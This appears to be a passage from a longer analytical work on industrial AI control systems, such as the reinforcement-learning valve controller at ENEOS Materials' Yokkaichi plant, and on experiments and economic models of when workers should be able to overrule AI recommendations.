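Bainbridge suggested two kinds of practice. Operators could take manual control for a short period in every shift, or they could train on a simulator. Half an hour of manual control in each of 220 shifts would give an operator 110 hours a year. This would maintain their feel for a valve, but only in normal conditions, which the Iwakuni operator had already experienced. A simulator can reproduce a failure. Even a crude one can teach how a process behaves, although training quick reactions requires an accurate one. But nobody can program a fault they have not thought of, so Bainbridge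 wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. An exercise in which the stirring stopped would have been valuable at Iwakuni, but whoever wrote it would first have had to see the danger that the risk assessments missed.

Mitsui Chemicals had opened a central training centre in 2006, partly because its veterans were retiring. About 650 people a year took its courses, according to a survey of the centre's safety education by researchers who visited in February 2014. The 2012 explosion happened even though the company had this centre, which is a reason not to treat a training centre as sufficient, though it does not show that the courses were poor.

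The company has since used simulators to train software as well. In *スマート保安の取り組みについて* (2023), Mitsui Chemicals describes a system, developed with NEC and two other partners, that recommends settings for non-routine operations. It learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator, so it is another contrast to models of expert judgement. On a training plant the system cut the time needed to raise production by 40 per cent, and the company aimed to introduce it at a real plant in the 2024 financial year. Mitsui Chemicals expects it to let anyone carry out such operations in the best way. Newcomers would then already have recommended settings on the screen when they met the rare events that used to teach operators most.

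## ENEOS Materials' distillation column, from advice to autonomous control

Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, used to reset two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, day and night. Since 2022 an AI controller has done the job. It learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, not by copying operators' moves, so it is another contrast to learned models of expert judgement. Operators and engineers still influenced it by choosing its goal, setting its limits and reviewing its behaviour before the company connected it to the valves.

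### Two valves and three aims

The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber that was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of tyres and hoses, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Its heat comes partly from steam, which costs money, and partly from waste heat, which is free but unsteady. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as they could while meeting the product's quality standard. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the outside temperature.

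Much of the process already ran automatically. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. He said the company did not want to replace automatic controls that worked well, so it looked for a process that still needed operators to act often. He spoke at a conference held by Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company that supplied the controller and sponsored the article.

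Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* is the closest thing to an account from the control room. It includes an interview with four members of the production team, who said that they had tried and failed to automate the valves by conventional methods, that operators had a heavy workload, and that everyone wanted to automate the job. Two of the four were the team's manager and deputy manager, and the supplier published the interview, so it may leave out operators who disagreed. Their claim that everyone wanted automation is still believable, because although resetting the same valves 96 times a day takes judgement, it is probably not a skill that many people would fight to keep.

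### Putting expertise into a score

Yokogawa (2023) quotes Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology who helped develop the learning method. He said that the key to reinforcement learning is the design of the reward, and that building knowledge of process control into it makes the controller more reliable. The companies do not give the score they used at Yokkaichi, but an invented one shows how much depends on it:

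$$r=-(w\,d+q)$$

Here $d$ is how far the liquid is from its target level, in per cent, $q$ is the number of units of steam used, and $w$ is a weight the designer picks. Suppose one way of setting the valves keeps the level within 1 per cent of the target and uses 6 units of steam, while another lets it drift by 4 per cent and uses 2. With $w = 1$, they score −7 and −6, so the controller learns to let the level drift. Raising $w$ to 2 changes the scores to −8 and −10, so the controller learns to hold the level steady.

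Operators made this trade-off each time they reset the valves by hand, but the designer of a score makes it once, in advance. The production team told Yokogawa that the current model keeps the level within about 5 per cent of its target, and that they would like to narrow this to about 2 per cent. In the example, a 2 per cent limit would rule out the setting that uses less steam, however much it saved.

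Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa explained in an interview for *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025) that the controller receives a growing penalty as it moves away from the desired outcome. This discourages dangerous moves but doesn't make them impossible, because a large enough reward elsewhere could outweigh the penalty. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints, limits that a controller must never break, as still a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. ENEOS Materials therefore put rule-based limits around the model and kept the plant's existing alarms and interlocks.

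### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute introduced the algorithm in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) and usually shorten its name to FKDPP. According to Gopalakrishnan, it extends a method that Matsubara's laboratory developed to quickly train robots with many moving parts.

A controller that has made only a few trials has poor estimates of which moves are good. If it always switched to the move that looked best, one misleading trial could send it badly wrong. Dynamic policy programming changes the odds of each move gradually:

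$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,Q(s,a)}$$

In this formula, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the chance of choosing move $a$ in state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated total score that follows, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the controller reacts to each new estimate. Suppose the controller is equally likely to open a valve, leave it alone or close it, and its first estimates are 2, 1 and 0, in that order. With $\eta = 0.69$, each extra point doubles a move's odds relative to the others, so the chances become 57, 29 and 14 per cent. If the next trials reverse the estimates to 0, 1 and 2, all three chances return to a third. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021), a later paper in the same line of research, also limits how far a policy can change at each step.

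The "kernel" in the name is a function that measures how similar two situations are. It lets the controller apply what it learns when the level is 3 per cent too high, with slightly less weight, to a level 4 per cent too high. The controller therefore has to try fewer situations.

"Factorial" means that the algorithm splits a decision into parts, such as one for each valve. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and nine have almost two million. Learning preferences for each valve separately means considering only 10 moves for two valves and 45 for nine. The reduction is small for the two valves at Yokkaichi, but in much larger systems it makes the method practical.

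In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested a version with a faster kernel calculation. They used a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. The algorithm learned a stable way to run the plant and increased production, although it was not given a mathematical model of the plant. It performed about as well as an advanced controller that had such a model.

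Yokogawa emphasises how quickly FKDPP learns. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, report in *Smart control, real impact* that it achieved stable control of simulated processes such as distillation in about 30 rounds of learning. That figure excludes the work people do before and between those rounds. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a 2022 paper on the same simulated vinyl acetate process, notes that much of the time needed to set up such an algorithm goes on trial and error, including adjusting its parameters. Gopalakrishnan expects a complete industrial project to take one to two years.

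### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020. JSR, which still owned the plant, chose the problem, supplied plant information and assessed whether the system was safe, while Yokogawa built and maintained the AI (Yokogawa, 2022). JSR therefore set the system's goal and had a large say in its limits, but Yokogawa had the technical ability to change the model.

| Stage | Who chose the valve settings | Who could reject the AI's choice |
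|---|---|---|
| Training in a simulator | Operators, as before | Nobody needed to, as no real valve moved |
| Engineering review | Operators, as before | Engineers, who could send the model back for more training |
| Six months of advice | Operators, after seeing the AI's recommendation | Operators, each time |
| Closed loop | The AI, within set limits | Operators, by switching it off |

In the first stage, the companies trained the algorithm on a simulated column. Yokogawa announced that they built the simulator from the plant's design information, while Sakura said they used actual plant data. They may have used both. If they used operating records, operators' past work helped show how the column responds to valve changes, but the algorithm still had to learn for itself how to run the column.

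Engineers then compared the model's choices with past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. According to Sakura, they sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear. They could therefore veto the whole model, which operators could not do. Rejecting behaviour that is hard to explain can make a controller safer, but it can also rule out good control strategies that the reviewers do not understand.

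For the next six months, the AI recommended valve settings, and operators decided whether to type them into the plant's control system. Yokogawa's checks included whether veteran operators were satisfied with the recommendations. The operators seem to have had time to judge them. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, an operator would see 32 in an eight-hour shift, and the AI would make about 17,500 in six months.

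The companies do not report how many of these the operators rejected, or why, which makes it harder to judge how much authority the operators had. If they rejected many at first and fewer after each revision, their judgement was probably improving the model. If they accepted nearly everything from the first day, the model may already have been very good, or they may have been approving settings without much thought.

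Sakura said the six-month review reduced the risk and also helped operators understand and trust the model. *スマート保安事例集*, the Japanese economy ministry's casebook on projects it subsidised in the 2020 financial year, reports similar advice from Yokogawa and JSR. The two companies held a workshop for everyone involved and recommended dealing with workers' worries one by one, especially in companies where shop-floor workers have a strong say. This is reasonable, but persuading people to trust a model can conflict with asking them to find its faults.

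### Asking permission to use the off switch

The 35-day closed-loop test ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. During the test, several operators phoned a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the AI. The team told Yokogawa that the AI's unexpected valve movements had made operators slightly uneasy at first.

Operators could switch the AI off, so they appeared to have the right to override it, but the calls suggest that some were unsure whether they could do so on their own judgement. Stopping it would also have interrupted a demonstration that two companies had spent nearly 18 months preparing with a government subsidy. Sakura reported that nobody took over manually during the test. This does not show that operators felt free to take over, because the product met its standard throughout and there may have been no need.

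The production team said they were not worried about the AI because they could stop it and return to normal operation if something went wrong. For these two valves, normal operation meant resetting them by hand, since conventional automatic control had failed to manage them. After four years with little practice, operators may find that harder than they did in 2022.

The team says the AI sometimes makes moves that "humans would never think of", and that people can gain new know-how by watching it. At Daicel, knowledge passed from veterans into the software, but here operators may also learn from it. How much they learn depends on whether they can work out the reason for a move. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" as a benefit of the system but gives no example of an explanation an operator would see.

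The team also has some say in changing the model and can refuse a new version, though it depends on Yokogawa's technology to build one. In April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, the plant started running a new version that Yokogawa had modified based on ENEOS Materials' analysis of how the first one behaved. The team later said that another version was in preparation and that they could go back to the current one if the new one did not work.

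### The evidence for the results

The first test lasted 840 hours. Operators resetting the valves four times an hour would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time. The AI may have made more, since it was partly intended to give finer control than operators could manage by hand.

Yokogawa reports that the controller cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. The companies do not give tonnages or say how much steam use varied between operators. If the best shifts already used far less than the worst, ENEOS Materials might have achieved part of the saving by teaching everyone the best shift's methods.

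The companies' accounts also leave some doubt about how well a single version of the model coped with changes at the plant. In 2023 Yokogawa said that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during the maintenance shutdown. But in a later interview feature it said that a new, more stable version took over after that shutdown. Both statements can be true if the old version would still have worked. In that case, most of the first year's record, including its response to outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year, comes from the new version.

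Sakura said in 2026 that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without any problem related to the model. This is the most convincing result, even though it also comes from the company. ENEOS Materials has to sell the butadiene or make rubber from it, and would be unlikely to keep a controller that regularly spoiled it.

There is little independent evidence. JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days* repeats the companies' announcement without checking the results. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from a council of three Japanese ministries, describes the project before the closed-loop test, when operators still made every decision. It explains how the developers planned to assess the system's reliability but gives no results from the plant.

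Two of the people involved, Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa and Masataka Masutani of JSR, knew each other from the committee that wrote the economy ministry's guidelines on evaluating the reliability of AI in plant safety. This overlap is understandable because few people in Japan had the necessary expertise, but it makes an outside check more important.

Based on its own survey, Yokogawa described the 2022 test as the first in the world in which AI directly changed valve settings in a chemical plant. Whether that is true depends on what counts as AI, because fuzzy controllers had been adjusting cement kilns directly since around 1980. In 2023, Yokogawa made the narrower claim that its system was the first reinforcement learning AI that a company had formally adopted for direct control of a plant.

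### Kawasaki and the aim of making skill matter less

ENEOS Corporation, which belongs to the same group, developed a different system for its Kawasaki refinery with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) reports that the system has run a butadiene extraction unit there since January 2023. The system makes predictions from the readings of 363 sensors and adjusts nine valves at once to control 13 quantities, such as temperatures and flow rates.

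Process Worldwide's *Autonomous Plant Operations is Now Possible with Artificial Intelligence* explains that the system learned from the plant's past data, supplemented by simulated data, to predict future sensor readings and the valve movements required. If it predicts that a reading will go above its upper limit, it moves a valve beforehand. The past data reflect what operators did with the valves, so the system is closer than the Yokkaichi controller to a learned model of expert judgement. But it seems to have learned mainly how the plant responds to valve movements, and it uses its predictions to find settings that may be better than the operators' own.

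According to the ministries' summary, the developers planned to convert production and energy efficiency into a single amount of money, which the AI would try to keep high. The prices they chose would therefore serve the same purpose as the weight $w$ in the invented score. The developers also wanted the AI to warn when conditions were outside the range it had trained on, which is useful only if someone in the control room knows how to respond.

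ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the company's aim as automatic operation "independent of human skills", at a time when experienced operators are becoming scarce. In the economy ministry's casebook, the company says it hopes to run plants with fewer people in an emergency such as an epidemic, and to move staff from the controls to inspecting equipment. Inspection also takes skill, so this move could change operators' skills without reducing them overall, if the company trains them for it.

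The Yokkaichi project had much the same aim. Yokogawa and JSR told the ministry that they wanted to end the plant's dependence on particular people, and the ministries' summary lists a possible reduction in round-the-clock staff among the benefits. The companies have since talked more about reducing operators' workload. In *Yokogawa's Autonomous Ambition*, Hiroaki Kanokogi, who helped invent FKDPP and runs Yokogawa Digital, told Tate that it was wasteful to assign a scarce and expensive expert to manual control and that the AI freed that person for more valuable work, though he did not say what the operators at Yokkaichi did with the time.

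The projects differed more in how they gave the AI authority. The ministries' March 2021 summary shows an operator at Yokkaichi checking each recommendation, while the Kawasaki design sends the AI's output straight to the plant. ENEOS and Preferred Networks tested their system for two days in 2021, then ran repeated tests before continuous operation began. The two-day trial covered 25 quantities and 12 valves, more than the system controlled in 2023. The companies may have narrowed the system's job to make it more dependable, or counted differently.

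The companies say the Kawasaki system is more economical and efficient than manual operation, but they publish no figures for the savings. They also provide no accounts from operators, so it is hard to know how often people at Kawasaki intervene or whether they think the system's results are better than their own.

### Closed-loop control in late 2026

ENEOS and Preferred Networks have moved on to a harder process. In January 2024 their AI began continuously operating a unit that separates crude oil into products such as petrol and diesel. Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024) reports that the AI monitors 24 key quantities and adjusts 13 valves. ENEOS says the unit has as many as 930 sensors. The two companies plan to introduce the system at other ENEOS refineries and later sell it to other firms.

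Yokogawa has sold its controller as a commercial service since February 2023. Gopalakrishnan told Purdum that the Saudi oil company Aramco had used several of its AI controllers together at one facility. In a trial at a Japanese brewery, he said, the technology shortened fermentation from 336 hours to 240. He also said that customers had mostly asked for AI that gave advice a couple of years earlier, but were becoming more willing to let it act.

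It is hard to tell how widespread this is. Most of the known cases come from suppliers, who have more reason to announce a successful trial than to report that a plant has switched a controller off. Adoption also seems slow within individual companies. The Yokkaichi team wanted to use the AI in the next stage of rubber production, but Sakura's 2026 talk still centred on the one column. He recommended using AI only where conventional control falls short, which would leave the control of many valves unchanged.

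Companies that discuss fully autonomous factories often mean more than the control of valves. Siemens, the German engineering company, and the chipmaker Nvidia are developing an AI-run factory and have shown the first tools at a working Siemens plant in Erlangen, Germany. Alexander Levi of Kommersant FM reported in October 2026 that full autonomy was still a goal. When an order arrives, an AI planner proposes ways to fulfil it. The company tests these proposals on a digital copy of the factory to see how they would affect its workload and other orders, and a person makes the final decision.

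Human approval is easier to keep for production scheduling than for valve control at Yokkaichi. A planner can take time to compare two schedules, and nothing on the factory floor has to change until someone chooses one. But the AI proposes the schedules, and much of the evidence about them comes from the digital copy. The planner's authority therefore depends on being able to question that evidence or ask for a schedule the AI did not suggest.

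Erlangen also uses AI to prepare automatic inspection of circuit boards before the factory has made any. An inspection system normally learns from examples of good and faulty boards that the factory has already built. Here, it learns from thousands of software-generated pictures of a new board, some with defects. Siemens says this can reduce the engineering work by up to 85 per cent. Using artificial pictures gives the people who choose which defects to simulate more influence over what the system will reject.

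## Experiments in which workers can overrule a model

Even a full count of the AI recommendations that operators at Yokkaichi rejected would not show whether the operators were right. A worker who overrides a model may have information the model lacks, such as the smell of caramel at the evaporator, or may be mistaken, and the log looks the same either way. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart with experiments in which they know the right answer or can measure the loss from an override.

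Most of the models in these experiments did not learn their choices from workers, so they differ from learned models of expert judgement. A packing algorithm at Alibaba comes closest, because its designers trained part of it on what packers did when they ignored its instructions.

### Inspectors with and without an explanation

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. The researchers asked 56 people from a single shift to judge photographs of 200 circuit boards in 35 minutes. They excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 averaged almost 14 years' experience.

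Of the 200 boards, 28 had a defect such as a missing component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison, along with a model's score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 meant a defect was more likely. The researchers also showed some workers, chosen at random, a heatmap that coloured the parts of the board where the model had found something unusual.

| | Workers with the score only | Workers with the score and heatmap | Model alone |
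|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good boards passed and defective boards rejected) | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Model's correct verdicts that workers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Model's wrong verdicts that workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model would have done unchecked, because they overturned more of its correct verdicts than they fixed wrong ones. The model's results imply that it misjudged five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and rejecting three good boards. A typical worker with only the score would have corrected about four of those five verdicts but overturned about 13 of the 195 correct ones. With the heatmap, a typical worker would have corrected nearly all five and overturned about three.

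Senoner and colleagues knew which boards were defective, so they could mark each override as right or wrong, but this does not show why a worker was right. The workers and the model were given the same photographs, so neither had extra information about the boards, though the workers had experience. When the researchers repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from showing people where to look.

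Explanations do not always help people catch a model's errors. In a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Those shown heatmaps as explanations were more accurate overall because they followed more of the model's correct verdicts. But they overruled only 50.8 per cent of its wrong ones, while radiologists who saw just a score overruled 57.7 per cent.

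### When the worker has information the model lacks

Testing the caramel case requires giving people a fact that the model lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an online experiment that did this with 752 participants playing hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct answer.

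The extra rating raised the accuracy of final decisions by 18.2 points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation and by 15.0 points among those who also read a long version of its reasoning. Those who read the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even though they knew what it was missing. A shorter version of the reasoning had much the same effect.

This seems to contradict the Siemens result, but the two experiments used different kinds of explanation. A heatmap marks a spot on a board where an inspector can look to see whether a component is missing. The written reasoning was limited to education and experience, so participants couldn't use it to check whether personality fit should change the answer. An operator who smells caramel while reading an explanation on a screen that the temperature is fine is in the same position as the hiring participants. The hiring task was artificial,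 though, and experienced operators may trust their sense of smell more than the online participants trusted a number.

People can also give a model too much weight by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a thermometer reading puts the odds that a filter is blocked at 3 to 1, and the sound of the pump divides those odds by four. The odds are then 3 to 4, so the filter is probably clear. A model that uses the same thermometer reading then predicts a blockage. If the operator treats this prediction as new evidence and triples the odds, they become 9 to 4, and the operator changes a filter that was probably fine.

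*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake mathematically. When the person and the AI share little evidence, the AI always helps. When they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes decisions worse, so the firm does better to withhold it, but a sufficiently capable AI still helps.

### Packers who chose another box

In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm prescribes which items a worker should put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies workers who departed from these instructions, which they did for 5.8 per cent of packages. About three-quarters of these departures were switches to a larger box, and packing took about 50 per cent longer, according to *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023).

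*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* distinguishes two causes of workers departing from an algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the worker cannot or does not want to follow the instructions exactly. The size of the box a packer chooses can help identify the cause. A packer who fits an order into a smaller box than prescribed has found a better solution, because the algorithm is meant to save space. A larger box is harder to interpret, because the packer may have given up on a fiddly arrangement or may have found that an item was bulkier than recorded. Extra packing time does not distinguish between these explanations, since an awkward order would be slow to pack in any box.

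The researchers trained a program to predict when a worker would switch to a larger box than the algorithm prescribed, and had the algorithm prescribe the larger box from the start. In a two-week experiment in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, they randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the packages the program singled out, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Olin Blog (2021), published by the business school where one of the researchers worked, put the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year. The savings from fewer delays would outweigh any extra cost of larger boxes.

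The experiment is good evidence that anticipating overrides saves time. It is weaker evidence about the overrides themselves, because it varied the algorithm and left every packer free to switch boxes. The packers influenced the model because their overrides became its training data, but they had no right to change it, and the researchers decided which habits to build in. A packer who could have fitted an order into the smaller box may now get the larger one by default.

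A firm can let people override a system even if they are often wrong. Imdahl describes a program that predicts which recommended orders a planner is likely to improve and sends the rest through automatically. It automated more than 70 per cent of orders. Planners adjusted 5.9 per cent of the remainder, and 47 per cent of those adjustments were improvements. Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. If an improvement is worth $p$, a failure to improve costs $s$, and the planner's time costs $c$ per order, then review pays as long as the number of failures per improvement stays below

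$$\frac{p-c}{s+c}$$

With $p$ = €100, $s$ = €40 and $c$ = €5, the limit is 95/45, or about two failures for each improvement.

A high rate of compliance does not prove that the advice is good. In another Alibaba experiment, which Olin Blog also describes, 50 warehouse workers collected items for orders over 15 days in 2019. Half got their tasks from a machine and half from a person secretly following the same algorithm. The workers considered the machine fairer and were 17 to 19 per cent more efficient when it handed out the tasks.

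### When to take the engineer out of the search

Companies can also let a person make decisions up to a certain point and a program make them after that. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, tested this at Lam Research, an American maker of chip-factory equipment. They built a simulation of plasma etching, in which reactive gas cuts a tiny, deep hole in a film on a silicon wafer.

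A player chose a recipe of 11 settings, such as pressure, gas flows and temperature, and got back six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 in game money, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. The aim was to meet all six targets as cheaply as possible.

Three senior and three junior engineers played. The seniors spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress, and the best of them finished for $105,000. Three search algorithms with no knowledge of etching then made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 beat the best engineer. The researchers let one unsuccessful attempt continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

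The algorithms did much better when they took over from the engineer partway through, with the engineer's data and a narrower range of settings to search. The researchers tried five handover points. With a handover at the third, the best algorithm reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000, less than half the engineer's cost. It had too little guidance when it took over earlier, and by the later handovers the engineer had already spent money on experiments that contributed little. Engineers were good at getting close to the target but struggled to get all six measurements right at the same time, whereas the algorithms could adjust many settings at once.

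The best handover point depends partly on the price of tests in the game. Engineers usually tested four recipes in a batch, at $1,250 each, while the algorithms tested one at a time for $2,000. Cheaper single tests would favour an earlier handover. A real plant would have to choose when to hand over without having run the search hundreds of times.

Kanarik and colleagues assessed at which stages the engineer's judgement was useful by measuring whether more of the engineer's data lowered or raised the final cost. The engineer had no further say after handing over to the algorithm, so there were no overrides to classify. They warn that engineers will need to resist intervening when an algorithm tries recipes that look wasteful. That may be right, but the experiment provides no evidence that intervening would have done harm, because nobody could intervene. In a real reactor, an engineer might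 also notice a fault that the simulator did not include.

### Supervising an AI agent

A much larger experiment tested live takeovers in customer service. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 workers on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, who handled 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that answered routine enquiries, while still handling harder ones themselves. The other workers answered all their chats without the agent. An algorithm could hand a chat to the supervisor if it detected trouble, and supervisors could also take over on their own judgement.

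The agent shortened chats, but customers gave routine chats much lower ratings. Supervisors preserved quality when the agent passed them a problem it could not solve. They were less effective when the algorithm brought them in only after a customer was frustrated, and they then sent fewer messages and offered less help. When supervisors chose to step in, they tended to do so earlier and limited the damage. However, Alibaba did not randomise which chats went wrong, and the angry customers may have had harder problems.

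A distillation column can drift far enough to make recovery difficult, so the value of an override depends on when the operator takes over as well as on whether the operator knows what to do.

Workers sometimes overrule a model for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), online workers sorted images with advice from an AI that they knew was 85 per cent accurate. They followed the advice less often when a human resources specialist, whose feedback affected their chance of another job, could see how much they relied on it. The images and advice did not depend on who was watching, so the extra overrides reflected concern about appearances rather than better information. Factory workers might feel the opposite pressure, to follow the model, and perhaps the operators at Yokkaichi who phoned before stopping the AI did.

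The most direct way to measure the value of overrides is to block some of them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this in a field experiment on pricing that covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, they blocked only human price changes that an algorithm predicted would do worse than others. The experiment therefore tests whether a firm can identify bad overrides in advance, but cannot measure the value of a typical one. A factory would need similar caution, since blocking an operator's response to a real emergency could injure someone.

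### Authority and the effort to find things out

These experiments mostly take a worker's knowledge as given. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) ask why a worker would make the effort to acquire it. In their model, a boss and a worker face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns which is best with probability $E$, and the worker does so with probability $e$, which rises with the worker's effort. The worker chooses how much to find out, whereas in Garicano's model the firm decides what to teach each worker.

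If a boss with formal authority is informed, the boss's preferred project goes ahead. Because choosing without information could be disastrous, an uninformed boss approves whatever an informed worker proposes, which gives the worker real authority.

In a simple version, the worker gets a benefit of 1 from the worker's own preferred project and a share $\beta$ of that from the boss's. Effort costs $e^2/2$. Under the boss's authority, the worker's expected payoff is

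$$\beta E+(1-E)e-\frac{e^2}{2}$$

A little more effort brings a gain at the rate $1-E$, since it pays off only when the boss is uninformed, and a cost at the rate $e$. The worker therefore stops at $e=1-E$. If the worker has formal authority, the payoff is

$$e+(1-e)\beta E-\frac{e^2}{2}$$

An informed worker now always gets a payoff of 1, and an uninformed one can still accept the boss's suggestion. The worker's best effort is $e=1-\beta E$, which is higher because nobody can overrule the worker.

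Aghion and Tirole's theory is about people, but it also applies if a learned model supplies the boss's information. Suppose $\beta=0.5$, and the company replaces a model that finds the answer 20 per cent of the time with one that finds it 80 per cent of the time.

| | $E=0.2$ | $E=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's effort if the firm has authority | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Worker's effort if the worker has authority | 0.9 | 0.6 |
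| Chance that the worker or the model knows, if the firm has authority | 84% | 84% |
| Chance that the worker or the model knows, if the worker has authority | 92% | 92% |

The chance that somebody knows the answer is the same with the better model, because the worker puts in less effort and learns less. The chances are exactly equal because of the chosen values, 0.2 and 0.8, but the worker's effort would also fall with other values. The firm still gains from the better model because its preferred choice goes ahead more often.

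Who should have authority depends on how closely the worker's aims match the firm's. If the firm's payoff is 1 from its own preferred choice and 0.8 from the worker's, it should give the worker authority when it has the weak model (an expected payoff of 0.74, against 0.71 if it keeps authority). With the strong model, it should keep authority (0.83, against 0.80 if it gives authority to the worker). These figures ignore the cost of the models. Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that bosses should keep authority over decisions they are already very well informed about.

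The theory assumes that an informed boss is right and that an uninformed boss knows they are uninformed. Learned models do not always fit these assumptions, because they also give answers in situations their data does not cover, as the evaporator model did. A firm that counts such answers as knowledge will overestimate $E$ and take too much authority away from its workers.

Aghion and Tirole also examine when a worker would help inform the boss, which resembles helping to train a model. When the boss has authority, the worker gains from helping only if $\beta$ is greater than $e$. With the weak model, effort is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the worker is better off keeping quiet. A worker with formal authority benefits from a better-informed boss, who can make suggestions but cannot impose them. If this carries over to factories, operators who kept the right to reject the software's recommendations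 would have more reason to answer honestly in an interview like Daicel's.

### Why a firm might choose a less reliable model

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans add an AI to this kind of model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The AI's choices are closer to what the firm wants, but the firm may also need a person to make the effort to learn which choices are good. When it does, it is more likely to leave authority with the person, and it may invest less in the AI's reliability or even adopt a biased AI. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger that people will stop making an effort to falling asleep at the wheel. In it, Athey says that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

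The earlier figures show how a better model could leave a firm worse off. If the firm keeps authority, its expected payoff is 0.71 with a model that knows the answer 20 per cent of the time. With a model that knows it half the time, the worker's effort falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the payoff falls to 0.70. With one that knows it 80 per cent of the time, the payoff rises to 0.83. In this example, the firm has reason to keep the least reliable model if the replacement is mediocre, but not if it is excellent.

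Effort here means gathering information about the current decision. Ide's model of apprenticeship suggests a further reason to leave some decisions to workers if the firm also wants skilled people in ten years. But deliberately running a worse model immediately increases scrap or steam use. Giving workers the final say over a good model, or regular practice without it, may preserve their skill with less waste.

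### Do workers learn less when the model is better?

The experiments only partly support this prediction. At Siemens, both groups used the same model and had the same right to overrule it, so the results cannot show how the model or the right to overrule it affects effort. Workers with and without heatmaps spent about the same time on each board, roughly five seconds. A single session of 200 boards was also too short to show whether anyone's skill would decline. In the etching game, the researchers decided when the engineer stopped contributing, so the engineer had no choice about effort after that.

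The Taobao experiment comes closer. Wang and colleagues found that supervisors switched away less often from the harder chats that they still handled themselves. Some of the effort that the AI saved therefore went into other work, which a model of a single decision can't capture. Workers did put less effort into rescuing chats with frustrated customers, but Alibaba paid them for each routine chat whether or not they stepped in. Their low effort may therefore reflect pay or the unpleasantness of the task rather than a loss of authority. The experiment lasted only 17 days, so it also provides little evidence about learning.

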